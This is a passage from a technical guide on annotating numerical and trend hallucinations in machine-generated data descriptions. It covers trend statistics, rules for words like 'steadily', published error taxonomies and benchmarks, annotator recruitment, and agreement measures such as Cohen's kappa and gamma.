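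The rates are also less certain at the second and third levels. Two people independently labelled 50 outputs from each of four model versions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.88 for overt claims, 0.66 for covert-explicit ones and 0.45 for covert-implicit ones. Of the claims both people labelled as hallucinated, the program missed 1% at the first level, 47% at the second and 46% at the third.

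The program also raised false alarms. The 17.9% rate for the original model came mostly from faithful paraphrases of phrases like "remained stable", and Li and Liu put the model's true rate near zero. At the second level, the annotators disagreed about whether to count "3.3 billion" separately when a currency amount had already been marked.

### A one-page guideline for annotators

1. **Mark the claim.** Look for digits, but also for words such as "twice", "most", "half" and "stable".
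2. **Find the cells.** Write down the row, the column and the unit. If a cell you need is missing, label the claim unsupported unless the remaining data settle it.
3. **Write the calculation.** Use a calculator, a spreadsheet or the project's script, even for easy sums. For a percentage, write down the base first.
4. **Round once, at the end.** Start from the table's figures and never from a rounded result.
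5. **Enter the correct value.** Do this for claims that pass as well as for those that fail.
6. **Apply the rule for the wording.** Use the rounding rule for plain numbers and the table of approximate words for the rest. In a spreadsheet, the rounding rule is `=ABS(stated-correct)<=0.5*10^k`.
7. **Allow no tolerance for direction or rank.** For a superlative, check every cell in its range.
8. **Mark small misses.** If a figure would pass with its trailing zeros treated as rounding, or fails only because someone rounded too early, add "rounding only".
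9. **Note ambiguous wording.** If the guidelines do not settle what a phrase means, write down both readings and send the claim to the person in charge.

Here is the record for sentence 5 of the passenger example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By August North carried nearly twice as many passengers as South. |
| Cells | North, August: 149; South, August: 93 (thousands) |
| Calculation | `=149/93` |
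| Correct value | 1.60 |
| Stated value and rule | "Nearly" 2: from 1.9 to just under 2 |
| Relation to the data | Contradicted |
| Kind of claim | Comparison |
| Rounding only | No |

If the annotation includes the correct value, a second annotator can check the label in seconds. The builder can also change the tolerance later and recalculate the labels without anyone rereading the texts.

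## Judging descriptions of trends

An annotator who checks "North's traffic rose 24%" knows which calculation to do. "North grew steadily" is harder to check, because the annotator first has to choose a calculation, and reasonable choices give different answers. North's traffic dipped by 2.3% in April and 1.3% in August, so the sentence fails under a rule of no falls but passes if falls of under 5% are allowed.

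Choosing between the two rules is a matter of judgment, unlike checking that 149/93 = 1.60. A trend word sums up a whole series, so it leaves out some of the movement, and people differ on how much it may leave out. The judgment also depends on what the series measures. A 5% rise is small for a station's traffic, but a 5% rise in body temperature from 37°C is a high fever.

### How experts use trend words

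Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, asked two gas-turbine experts to describe 38 short stretches of sensor data. The two experts' descriptions never matched exactly. Often they preferred different words, such as "rise" and "increase", but some differences were more substantial. One expert described a signal as "Generally steady with a slow rising trend", while the other called it a rising trend with noise. A benchmark that treats "steady" and "rising" as opposites would mark the first description as self-contradictory. Both experts called the same six signals oscillations, but only one used the word for two others.

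The same researchers compared 1,119 weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs with the data the five forecasters had used. Reiter and Sripada report in *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases* that one forecaster used "by evening" for 18:00 in 30 of 37 cases, while another used it for midnight in 80 of 91. The program that matched phrases to data was right 86% of the time on phrases with a clear meaning, so its mistakes can't explain a difference this large. All five forecasters used "by midday" in much the same way.

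The forecasters also differed in how they described a falling wind. For some, "decreasing" meant a larger drop than "easing". Others chose by habit. Before the word "variable", one always wrote "easing" and another always wrote "decreasing". Rules learned from the data, which took account of the forecaster and the date, still picked the wrong verb 25% of the time, compared with 33% for always choosing the most common verb.

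Hiring experts as annotators therefore doesn't remove the need for written rules. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) describes a forecast generator that used consistent rules for turning data into words and avoided words that people interpreted differently. Forecast users seemed to prefer its texts to those written by people, partly because of the wording. A benchmark builder can't control a generator's vocabulary, but can find out how readers understand it. Reiter recommends using a questionnaire in Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, because writers know by intuition only how they themselves interpret a word.

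### Slope and Kendall's tau

The simplest way to check the direction of a trend is to compare the first and last values. For South, this gives a fall of 5.1%, but it leaves out the six months in between, including a rise to 101,000 in March.

A fitted slope uses every month. It is the slope of the straight line that lies closest to all the points, as measured by the squared vertical distances. If $x_t$ is the figure for month $t$, and $\bar t$ and $\bar x$ are the averages, South's slope is

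$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(x_t-\bar x)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2} = \frac{-40}{42} = -0.95$$

On average, then, South's monthly traffic fell by about 950 passengers with each month that passed.

Kendall's tau measures how consistently a series moves in one direction. It compares every month with every later month and ignores the size of the difference. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), which looks for trends in 25 years of body measurements, gives the count as

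$$S = \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(x_j - x_i)$$

Each pair adds 1 if the later value is higher, subtracts 1 if it is lower, and adds nothing if the two are equal. South's eight months form 28 pairs, of which 4 rise and 24 fall, so $S = -20$. With no ties, tau is $S$ divided by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{4-24}{28} = -0.71$$

A tau of −1 would mean that each month was lower than all the earlier ones, and a tau of 1 would mean that each was higher. North has a slope of 4.62 thousand a month and a tau of 0.86.

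Tau doesn't measure how fast a series rises or falls. If all of North's monthly changes were a tenth as large, tau would still be 0.86. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) therefore reports tau together with Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. One unusual month affects Sen's slope less than it affects a fitted line. For South, Sen's slope is −1.0, close to the fitted slope.

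All these measures show that South declined, but they can give conflicting results. If South's August figure had been 99,000, traffic would have ended 1% above January, but the fitted slope (−0.45) and tau (−0.36) would still be negative. "South's traffic was higher in August than in January" would be true, but "South's traffic trended upwards" would be hard to defend. A sensible rule is to compare the two endpoints when a sentence names them, and to require the endpoints and the slope to agree when it describes an overall trend.

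A significance test is a poor substitute for these rules. The Mann–Kendall test, which uses $S$, estimates how often a trend at least as strong as the observed one would appear if the values came in random order. Suppose a station's traffic rises every month from January to April. Four values have 24 possible orders, one of which rises throughout and one of which falls throughout, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 8.3%. The rise is not significant at the usual 5% level, but the sentence "traffic rose from January to April" is still true. Conversely, a total rise of only 0.1% can be highly significant in a long series with little noise.

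The test also assumes that the observations are independent, which monthly passenger numbers rarely are. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) applies the test to ten observations of a ratio, and notes that with so few, the test can reliably detect only fairly strong trends. The ratio fell throughout, which the paper treats as "a descriptive fact not requiring a p-value". Annotators are also checking descriptions, so they should not fail a sentence because the trend it describes is not statistically significant.

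### A rule for each part of a trend claim

"South has declined slightly since March" makes claims about direction, extent and period. Annotators should check each claim separately and fail the sentence if any is wrong. The thresholds below suit the passenger table, and builders should adjust them for other data.

| Part | Default rule | Alternative | Passenger example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: "South declined" | The last value is below the first, and the slope is negative | Tau is below zero | −5.1% and −0.95: passes. Tau is −0.71, so it also passes the alternative |
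| Period: "South has been falling since March" | The fall starts within one reading of the named month | The fall starts exactly in the named month | The high was in March: passes both |
| Extent: "South declined slightly" | "Slightly" means under 10%, "sharply" at least 20% | Compare the change with others in the data | 5.1%: passes |
| Steadiness: "North grew steadily" | No step in the other direction exceeds a fifth of the total change | No step in the other direction, or none of 5% or more | Largest fall 3,000, total rise 29,000: passes |
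| Stability: "South remained stable" | The total change is under 5%, and the highest value is at most 10% above the lowest | Fit lines to look for a change of direction | 5.1%: narrowly fails |
| Turning point: "North peaked in July" | July has the highest value, and a lower one follows | A fitted line rises before July and falls after it | 151, then 149: passes |
| Cycle: "North's traffic is seasonal" | Highs and lows recur at the same points in at least two full cycles | Correlate each value with the one a cycle earlier | Eight months of data: unsupported |
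| Relation: "The stations moved in opposite directions" | Apply the direction rule to each station | Compare the stations month by month | North rose and South fell: passes |

The wording of a trend claim determines which period the annotator checks. "South fell from January to August" passes because it only compares the two endpoints. "South has been falling since January" also puts the start of the decline in January, so it fails because traffic was higher in March. The guidelines need to set fixed dates for phrases such as "over the summer" and "early in the year", or annotators will interpret them differently, as the weather forecasters did.

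**Extent.** *What Is the Difference Between a Mountain and a Molehill?* (2023) collected labels for the shapes of line charts from online workers, to measure how phrases such as "sharp increase" and "gradual rise" differ. The workers labelled whole charts, so it was hard to link a word to one slope. For *SlopeSeeker* (2024), people labelled isolated slopes instead, which makes it easier to tell "slumping" from "crashing". These results are a useful starting point for thresholds, but rules for checking a table should use the numbers, because stretching a chart's vertical axis makes the same 5% decline look steeper.

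Percentage bands can also miss changes that stand out in a series. North's rise of 12,000 in May was only 9.4%, which is below a 20% threshold for "sharp". But it was 2.4 times North's median monthly change of 5,000, so a reader might well call it sharp. The builder could use percentage bands for changes over the whole period and compare single steps with the median step.

Requiring a minimum change also affects whether a series counts as rising or falling. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how discussion on a Reddit forum changed, fits a line to each feature and tests whether the fitted change exceeds 10%. South's fitted line falls by 6.7% from January to August, so South would not count as declining under a 10% minimum. That threshold makes sense for a study that looks for large changes, but it is too strict for checking "declined slightly".

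**Steadiness.** The rule that allows monthly falls of under 5% in a steady rise works for North, but the equivalent rule for declines doesn't work for South. It would pass "South declined steadily", because South's three monthly rises were 4.1%, 1.1% and 1.1%. But South's whole decline was only 5.1%. A better test compares the reversals with the total change. South's largest rise was 4,000, or 80% of its total decline of 5,000, so the sentence fails. A stricter reader might also expect "steadily" to mean roughly equal steps. North's rises ranged from 4,000 to 12,000, so "North rose steadily" would fail that test.

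A small total change isn't enough to call a series "stable", because the series can climb for four months and then fall back to where it started. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025) examines the word "stable" by fitting lines that may change slope at a break point. Two clearly different slopes suggest that the series was not stable. With eight monthly values, comparing the highest and lowest is simpler and less likely to find a break in random noise.

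**Turning points.** North had a small peak of 131,000 in March, but July was higher, so "North reached a small peak in March" is true and "North peaked in March" is false. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* looks for points where the slope changes from positive to negative, but its straight-line fits are less suited to brief spikes. One lower month after July is enough to support "peaked in July", but "has been in decline since July" needs at least two further readings.

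**Relations.** "The stations moved in opposite directions" is correct for the eight months as a whole, but the monthly changes had opposite signs in only four of the seven steps. If the sentence says "every month", the annotator should compare the monthly changes. Claims about gaps are also ambiguous, because the difference between two series can grow while the ratio shrinks. If one station goes from 100 to 140 and another from 50 to 80, the difference rises from 50 to 60 but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.75. "Gap" should mean the difference unless the text mentions a ratio.

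### Trend errors in ChartInsighter

*ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published list of trend errors. Its pilot study used 20 line charts of real data on subjects such as finance and energy. GPT-4, Claude 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each summarized every chart from its data table and a text specification. The 80 summaries contained 1,083 sentences and 199 errors. Four of the researchers sorted the errors independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on ten types.

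| Type | Share of the 199 errors | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trend direction | 22.1% | A rise becomes a fall, or the reverse |
| Detail omission | 22.1% | The summary leaves out important turns or whole series |
| Extremum | 12.6% | An ordinary value or local peak becomes the maximum or minimum |
| Junk description | 12.1% | The text is too vague or trivial to be useful |
| Multidimensional trend | 10.0% | The summary confuses several series or the relation between them |
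| Proportion perception | 9.1% | A minor change becomes "significant" |
| Range | 4.0% | A trend starts or ends at the wrong time |
| Cyclicality | 3.5% | A series without cycles becomes cyclical |
| Numerical value | 3.0% | A stated or calculated figure is wrong |
| Stability | 1.5% | A fluctuating series becomes stable, or the reverse |

Wang and colleagues explain that the share of numerical errors was low because the summaries rarely included claims that needed a calculation, so it doesn't show that the models were good at arithmetic. The low shares for cycles and stability may have a similar cause, but the study didn't count how many claims of each kind the models made.

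Detail omission and junk description account for 34.2% of the errors, although neither involves a false claim. "Some countries grow faster and others slower" is true but uninformative. Under the source-data standard, removing these two types leaves 131 errors and lowers the rate from 18.4 to 12.1 per 100 sentences. About a third of the remaining errors are wrong directions. Detail omission also covers sentences that describe an overall trend but leave out its fluctuations, so "North's traffic rose from January to August" could count as an error even though the table supports it.

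For proportion perception, an annotator judges whether a change is "significant" by comparing it with the rest of the line or with the other lines in the chart. In one of the paper's examples, a user objects to calling the decline in Britain's coal emissions after 1955 "sharp" because the declines in the United States were much sharper. The user might have accepted the same sentence if the chart had shown only Britain. Since the definition has no threshold, two annotators could apply it differently.

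After the pilot, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 75 line charts and 2,693 summary sentences. Each chart has a reference summary that people wrote or edited, and three generated summaries, one each from GPT-4, an earlier system called VL2NL and the researchers' own program, which made the fewest errors. The charts are split evenly into simple, moderate and complex. A simple chart typically has one or two significant peaks, a moderate one three or four, and a complex one more than four. Three researchers also considered length, the number of series and irregular movement, and agreed on the levels by discussion, so anyone adding charts would have trouble reproducing the levels exactly.

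Six people aged 23 to 28 with a background in data visualization labelled the generated summaries sentence by sentence. The researchers then reviewed the labels but did not report how often the annotators agreed. This omission matters most for types such as proportion perception, where careful annotators could easily disagree. The four pilot models are also old, so the shares are a guide to which errors to look for but probably a poor estimate of how often current generators make them.

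### Direction and extent in chart captions

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, did report agreement between annotators. Their data set, CHOCOLATE, contains 1,187 captions (5,323 sentences) that six systems wrote from images of charts. Seven annotators who had passed qualification tests labelled the sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence matched its chart, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators, was 0.63. The figure covers all kinds of error together, so agreement on trend words could be higher or lower.

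CHOCOLATE separates errors about a trend's direction from errors about its extent. For a chart of falling turnout in US midterm elections, it classes "increasing overall" as a trend error and "sharply decreasing overall" as a magnitude error. But its definition of a magnitude error contrasts a "sharp" increase with a "smooth" one, which mixes extent with steadiness. A series can rise smoothly and still rise a long way, so it is better to record extent and steadiness separately.

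Magnitude errors appeared rare in the full data set mainly because the captions seldom mentioned magnitude. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues took 30 captions per system from each of two chart collections and counted how many sentences made each kind of claim. Across all six systems, 16 of the 60 sentences about a trend's magnitude were wrong (27%), about the same rate as for sentences about its direction (59 of 224, or 26%). The systems date from 2023 and most worked directly from images, so some of these errors came from misreading the chart.

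### Scoring numbers without scoring trend words

A benchmark of time-series descriptions may not directly check trend words. Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) collected 1,746 captions for *CaTS-Bench*, describing series from 11 areas, including crime, retail sales and Covid-19. Four language models wrote drafts, which people checked and rewrote extensively. The automatic scores compare a generated caption's wording with the reference, match its numbers, and check stated averages, maximums and minimums with a 5% tolerance. No score directly tests a word such as "rose" or "steadily". If traffic rose from 120,000 to 149,000 and a generator writes "traffic fell from 120,000 to 149,000", only the comparison of wording could lower its score.

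Zhou and colleagues did check trend claims by hand in a separate set of captions by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Kind of claim | Number checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 467 | 98.0% |
| Downward | 328 | 99.7% |
| Stability | 45 | 97.0% |
| Fluctuation | 87 | 97.4% |

The ready-made statistics supplied with each series helped the model. Many series were also short. Those on road injuries averaged 3.6 values and those on population 5.0, too few for many complicated trends. The scoring scale had three levels: exact (within 0.05 of the true value), near (within 0.1) and incorrect. This scale works for a stated average but doesn't define when "fluctuating" is nearly right. The high scores are good evidence that the model got clear directions right, but weaker evidence about its use of words that annotators disagree on.

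*Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (Boileau, Helluy and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's descriptions of time series with a program's. The model, Pixtral Large, described the trend, noise and extremes of 200 artificial series. The program smoothed each series and classed its trend as increasing, flat or decreasing. It classed noise as low, medium or high from the variance. A language model that detects contradictions then compared the two descriptions. They agreed on the trend in 93% of cases and on noise in 95%.

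Most of the disagreements were over ambiguous cases, such as a series with large swings that might reasonably count as "increasing" or as having "no clear trend". Boileau and colleagues kept these cases and found no series that one side called increasing and the other decreasing. This suggests that programs can label clear directions reliably. It does not show that they can judge words like "steadily" or "sharply", because the program used only three broad trend classes. A single label also loses detail. One of the model's descriptions says that the series first rises, then fluctuates and falls towards the end, which the program has to reduce to one overall direction.

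Another approach tests whether a description identifies its data, which avoids having to define trend words. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LineupRL*, gave a language model a caption and four series of equal length with similar averages, spreads and extremes, and had it pick the one the caption described. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On CaTS-Bench, the model picked correctly from 80% of the captions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model. The results depend heavily on how the wrong answers are chosen. When the researchers made them by shuffling or reversing the real series, the model found the right one 72.5% of the time without reading a caption. The method rewards informative descriptions, but it can't label sentences. For example, "North grew steadily because of a new car park" would still lead a reader to North's data, even though the table doesn't mention a car park.

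### Borderline cases

Even with written rules, some claims fall close to a threshold. South's 5.1% decline just exceeds the 5% limit for "remained stable", and rounding the table to whole thousands could account for the difference. A builder can handle such cases with a fixed rule, a third label or the spread of the annotators' votes.

A fixed rule gives every claim a definite label that anyone can reproduce, but nearly identical claims on either side of the threshold get opposite labels. If the annotation record holds the calculated values, the builder can check how much the threshold matters by moving it slightly, for example from 5% to 4% and 6%, and reporting how many labels change. If many change, small differences in scores between generators or detectors mean little.

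With a third label, "borderline", annotators don't have to choose between pass and fail. Boileau and colleagues use a similar scale to compare descriptions, with 0 for a contradiction, 0.5 for a neutral result and 1 for a match. For a benchmark of sentences, it is clearer to leave borderline cases out of the main score and report their number. In the passenger example, this would exclude sentence 3. The simple detector introduced earlier, which flags sentences 3 and 4, would then have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.50. Its F1 was 0.40 when "steadily" passed and 0.67 when it failed. Annotators may use the label to avoid difficult checks, so they should have to write down two reasonable readings that give different results.

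Recording the spread of votes preserves disagreement between annotators. Reiter and Sripada asked 21 academics and postgraduates which of several people "knows Java", a programming language. Everyone accepted a person who could write complex programs, and nobody accepted one who had only heard of the language. Thirteen accepted someone who could write small programs but not large ones. A majority vote would record that case as "yes" and hide the eight people who were unsure or disagreed.

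Suppose 20 people judge "North grew steadily" and 6 reject it. The builder stores 0.3, the share who consider it hallucinated. If the detector flags the sentence, the flag counts as 0.3 of a true positive and 0.7 of a false positive, and the detector's F1 is 0.49. This scoring is fairer than using a hard label, but it requires many annotators. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the share is about 0.11 with 21 people and 0.29 with three. Votes reflect carelessness as well as real ambiguity, since an annotator may accept "steadily" after overlooking the dip in April. Showing everyone the monthly changes before they vote reduces this problem.

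For most benchmarks, the best plan is to collect votes in a small trial and use them to set the fixed rules. If most people accept "steadily" for series with dips as small as North's but reject it for series with larger dips, the threshold should fall between those two sizes. Annotators can then apply the rule to the whole benchmark and mark claims near the threshold as borderline, so that users of the benchmark can compute scores with and without them.

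## Running the annotation with people

Even careful annotators miss errors when they check a text against its data, and a figure they skipped looks the same in the record as one they checked and found correct. A benchmark builder therefore needs annotators who actually do the checking, more than one annotator per text, and a way to combine their labels. The work starts with a pilot and written guidelines, followed by recruitment, a qualification test and labelling. It ends with adjudication (turning several annotators' labels into one) and a final audit. Thomson and Reiter's basketball study is a good model because they published every step and the annotators' disagreements.

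### From the pilot to the labels

Thomson and Reiter began with pilot rounds, using different people from the main annotators. Some pilot annotators struggled with linguistic labels such as "incorrect referring expression", so the researchers replaced them with plain ones such as "incorrect name". Others put too many errors under "other", so the researchers wrote in the guidelines that this category was a last resort.

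The pilots also showed that annotators don't look up words they think they know. They disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some people count three players in a frontcourt and others two. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary but dropped it because it was not always effective and complicated the task. Few people would think to look up "steadily" either, so a builder should print the rule for such a word on the form, next to the sentence.

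The final guidelines were about four pages long and included basketball examples for each category. In their later article, Thomson and colleagues suggest giving annotators a few practice texts so they can ask questions before the main annotation starts.

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. At first, many workers spent little time on the task and submitted poor or empty annotations. This stopped when the researchers admitted only workers with Amazon's "masters" rating and a US bachelor's degree. They paid about $20 an hour. They advise hiring specialists for technical subjects such as medicine.

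New projects will have to recruit annotators outside Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon stopped taking new customers in July and set the platform's permanent closure for 30 September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor now recruit people for similar work. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) also cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models for their tasks. If annotators get their labels by pasting the table into a chatbot, and the builder then uses those labels to test language models as annotators, the models will seem to agree with people more than they do.

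In the qualification test, candidates annotated a story whose errors the researchers already knew, and had to find at least 70% of them. Of the 18 people who tried, ten made no effort and four made an effort but failed. Four passed, but one took no further work, which left three annotators. The researchers paid all 18 for taking the test. A candidate who marks every number in the story will find every wrong number, so a benchmark builder should also limit how many correct words a candidate may mark.

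The three remaining annotators, all men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball, each annotated all 21 stories independently. They marked each error in a Word document, chose a category and wrote a correction, with the game statistics available on a website. Thomson and Reiter had tried five annotators per text, but the results hardly changed and the cost rose considerably.

The researchers then combined the three annotations by majority vote. They ignored small differences in span boundaries and overruled labels that broke the guidelines, such as labeling a wrong day of the week as a wrong word instead of a wrong name. Where annotators had corrected the same sentence in different ways, the researchers chose the version with the fewest corrections, or followed the majority if that rule didn't settle it.

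### What the annotators found and missed

At least two annotators agreed on the category for 397 of the 418 errors on the resulting list. The table shows what the third annotator did.

| Category | Errors | Agreed | Chose another category or none | Marked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 18 | 42 |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 9 | 21 |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 24 | 27 |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
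| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 397 | 237 | 57 | 103 |

In 103 of the 160 disagreements (64%), the third annotator marked nothing, usually because they had missed a real error. For the other 21 errors on the list, all three annotators gave different answers, and in 14 of these, one annotator marked nothing.

All three annotators agreed on 67% of the number errors and 71% of the name errors, but on only 36% of the word errors. Agreement on trend claims is likely to be closer to 36%, because an incorrect "rose" or "steadily" is a word error.

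Thomson and colleagues later extended the work to 90 stories and audited the resulting list of 1,836 errors. For 1,040 of them, all three annotators had marked the same words and chosen the same category, so the researchers assumed these were valid. They showed the other 796 to four people, including the three original annotators, who did not see their earlier annotations. All four upheld 702 of these errors, and three of the four upheld another 57. The remaining 37, or 2% of the whole list, did not get a majority.

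The three annotators individually found 82%, 87% and 82% of the errors on the audited list, and every pair together found at least 95%. Thomson and colleagues conclude that two annotators are likely to find most errors in a text. However, an error entered the list only if at least two of the three had noticed it, so any pair was almost certain to do well. The individual figures are also too high, because the list leaves out errors that everyone missed.

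Planted errors give a fairer test. Thomson and colleagues had annotators check 40 basketball reports by human writers, and planted 355 simple errors in them so that the annotators would not become careless. At least two of the three annotators who checked each report found 94% of the planted errors. If each annotator finds an error with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three find it is

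$$3r^2 - 2r^3$$

This equals 0.94 when $r$ is about 0.85, close to the individual figures above. Subtler errors would probably give a lower value.

The annotators also found 63 errors in the human-written reports, or 1.6 per report, compared with 17 to 24 per story for the three generators. One writer gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34, and others seem to have copied figures from a neighbouring row or column. Some of the 63 are closer to differences of opinion. One writer called the Indiana Pacers "desperate", but the annotators thought it was too early for that because the team had won half its games and had 19 left. The human reports also contained more statements that the annotators could not check, 3.25 per report against about one for the generators, probably because the writers had first-hand information. Benchmark builders who want to use human-written texts as examples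 of faithful sentences therefore have to annotate them too.

### Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa

Percentage agreement is misleading when most sentences are faithful. If two annotators label 1,000 sentences and each flags 50 as hallucinated, with 25 flagged by both, they agree on 95% of all sentences but share only half of their flags.

| | B flags the sentence | B passes it |
|---|---|---|
| A flags the sentence | 25 | 25 |
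| A passes it | 25 | 925 |

They agree on 950 sentences, or 95%. But two people who each flagged 50 sentences at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$p_e = 0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.905$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.47$$

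This score is closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1), consistent with the annotators agreeing on only 25 of the 75 sentences that either of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. If each annotator had flagged 500 sentences and they had still disagreed about 50, the agreement would again be 95%, but kappa would be 0.90. Comparing the kappas of two benchmarks with very different hallucination rates is therefore risky.

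Fleiss' kappa, for three or more annotators, starts from the share of annotator pairs who agree on each sentence $i$. With $n$ annotators, of whom $n_{ij}$ choose label $j$, this share is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If two annotators flag a sentence and the third passes it, one of the three pairs agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all sentences replaces $p_o$. The expected agreement is the sum of the labels' squared shares.

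Thomson and Reiter report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, but this measures agreement on the type of error, not on whether there was one. Kappa falls to about 0.58 if "marked nothing" is counted as another possible answer, based on the published counts for the 418 errors. This figure still leaves out everything that only one annotator marked. A builder who reports a kappa should state which decision it covers.

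### Agreement on spans

Kappa requires all annotators to label the same fixed list of items. This works for sentences but not for error spans, because each annotator decides where a span starts and ends. Kappa could be calculated over single words, but a ten-word span would then count ten times as much as one wrong digit, and two adjacent errors would look like one long error.

Gamma, a measure designed for spans, first matches one annotator's spans with the other's and then measures how far apart the matched spans are. For two spans with starts $s_1$ and $s_2$, ends $e_1$ and $e_2$, and lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, the usual cost for a difference in position is

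$$d = \left(\frac{|s_1-s_2| + |e_1-e_2|}{l_1+l_2}\right)^2$$

A span without a partner has a penalty of 1, and a difference in category can add to the penalty. Suppose that in sentence 6 of the passenger example, "South declined slightly because of roadworks," one annotator marks "because of roadworks" and another only "roadworks". The starts are two words apart, the ends are the same and the lengths are 3 and 1, so the penalty is (2/4)², or 0.25, compared with 1 if the second annotator had marked nothing.

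A program looks for the matching with the lowest total cost and compares this cost, $\delta_o$, with the average cost for randomly placed spans, $\delta_e$:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\delta_o}{\delta_e}$$

A gamma of 1 means identical spans, and 0 means agreement no better than random placement. The score depends on how much weight the builder gives to position and category, so the builder should report these weights with it.

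### What to report besides kappa

The four counts in the table of 1,000 sentences are more useful than any single coefficient because readers can calculate other measures from them. One is the agreement on flagged sentences, which is the F1 one annotator would get if the other's labels were treated as correct. Here it is 2 × 25 / (50 + 50), or 0.50. With 1,000 sentences, a kappa of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.62.

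The counts also allow an estimate of how many errors both annotators missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. B found 25 of the 50 hallucinated sentences that A found. If B finds half of all hallucinated sentences, then B's own 50 must be half of the total:

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{25} = 100$$

The annotators found 75 hallucinated sentences between them, so about 25 more remain in the benchmark with the label "faithful". This estimate assumes that every flag was correct and that the annotators missed errors independently. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the real number is higher.

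Benchmark builders should also report agreement separately for numbers, comparisons and trends, because high overall agreement can come mostly from copied values and hide serious disagreement about words like "steadily".

### Majority vote, discussion and expert adjudication

A majority vote is simple and easy to reproduce. It works well when annotators notice most errors but badly when they don't, because it discards any error that only one annotator found. The table below compares it with a rule that keeps every error found by at least one of three annotators, again under the assumption that annotators miss errors independently.

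| Share of errors each annotator finds | Found by at least two of three | Found by at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 51% |

The bottom row is realistic for some tasks. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers to medical questions, divided into sections at the line breaks. The first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers. Of the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had at least two annotators, the annotators unanimously marked an error in only six and disagreed about 402.

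Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for further errors, and collected 834 sections with at least one sign of a possible error. Medical experts and fact-checkers, both recruited through Prolific, adjudicated all of them. The experts found errors in about 84% of the sections and the fact-checkers in about 75%. By either group's decisions, an individual first-pass annotator had found only about a fifth of the errors. Many of the missed errors were serious. The experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments, which they made before reading anyone's comments.

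GPT-5's precision as a detector depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. It was 2% against the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, and 90% after adjudication by either group. The 90% figure is biased in GPT-5's favour, because its findings had helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw.

Several features of the study probably make the annotators look worse than they were. The adjudicators sometimes counted missing information and faulty citations as errors, although the first-pass guidelines had not asked annotators to mark them. They also read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before deciding, so a persuasive but wrong comment could have influenced them. Checking a medical claim against all the published literature is also harder than checking a sentence against a table. But annotators also missed errors in an existing benchmark of medical answers.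 Cecil and Freedman had experts review sections of it that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had passed, and the experts found errors in 78% of them.

Expert adjudicators disagree too. Two experts judged the same 114 sections and agreed on 92, or 81%. But in 90 of those 92 cases, both found an error, and they would have agreed almost as often by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows the number of annotators to vary by item, was only 0.05. Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating one adjudicator's decision as definitive.

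Another option is to have annotators discuss difficult cases. Thomson and Reiter would ideally have done this, but it was hard to arrange on Mechanical Turk. Discussion quickly corrects oversights. An annotator who accepted "South was at its lowest in August" will change the label once a colleague points to the July figure. Discussion is less reliable for "North grew steadily", because the group may follow its most confident member. It is most useful in the pilot, where the result can become a written rule for every later sentence.

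In the main round, it is best to send every sentence that at least one annotator flagged to an adjudicator who knows the rules. The adjudicator should make a first judgment from the table before looking at the annotators' calculations, and needs subject expertise only if the rules depend on specialist terms. A second adjudicator should repeat some of the decisions to show how consistent they are.

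In the last step, a fresh annotator checks a random sample of the sentences that nobody flagged. In the example with 1,000 sentences, 925 had no flag, and about 25 of those were probably hallucinated. A sample of 100 would contain two or three. If the annotator finds none in 100, the true share of hallucinated sentences among those without a flag could still be as high as 3%.

### Annotation tools

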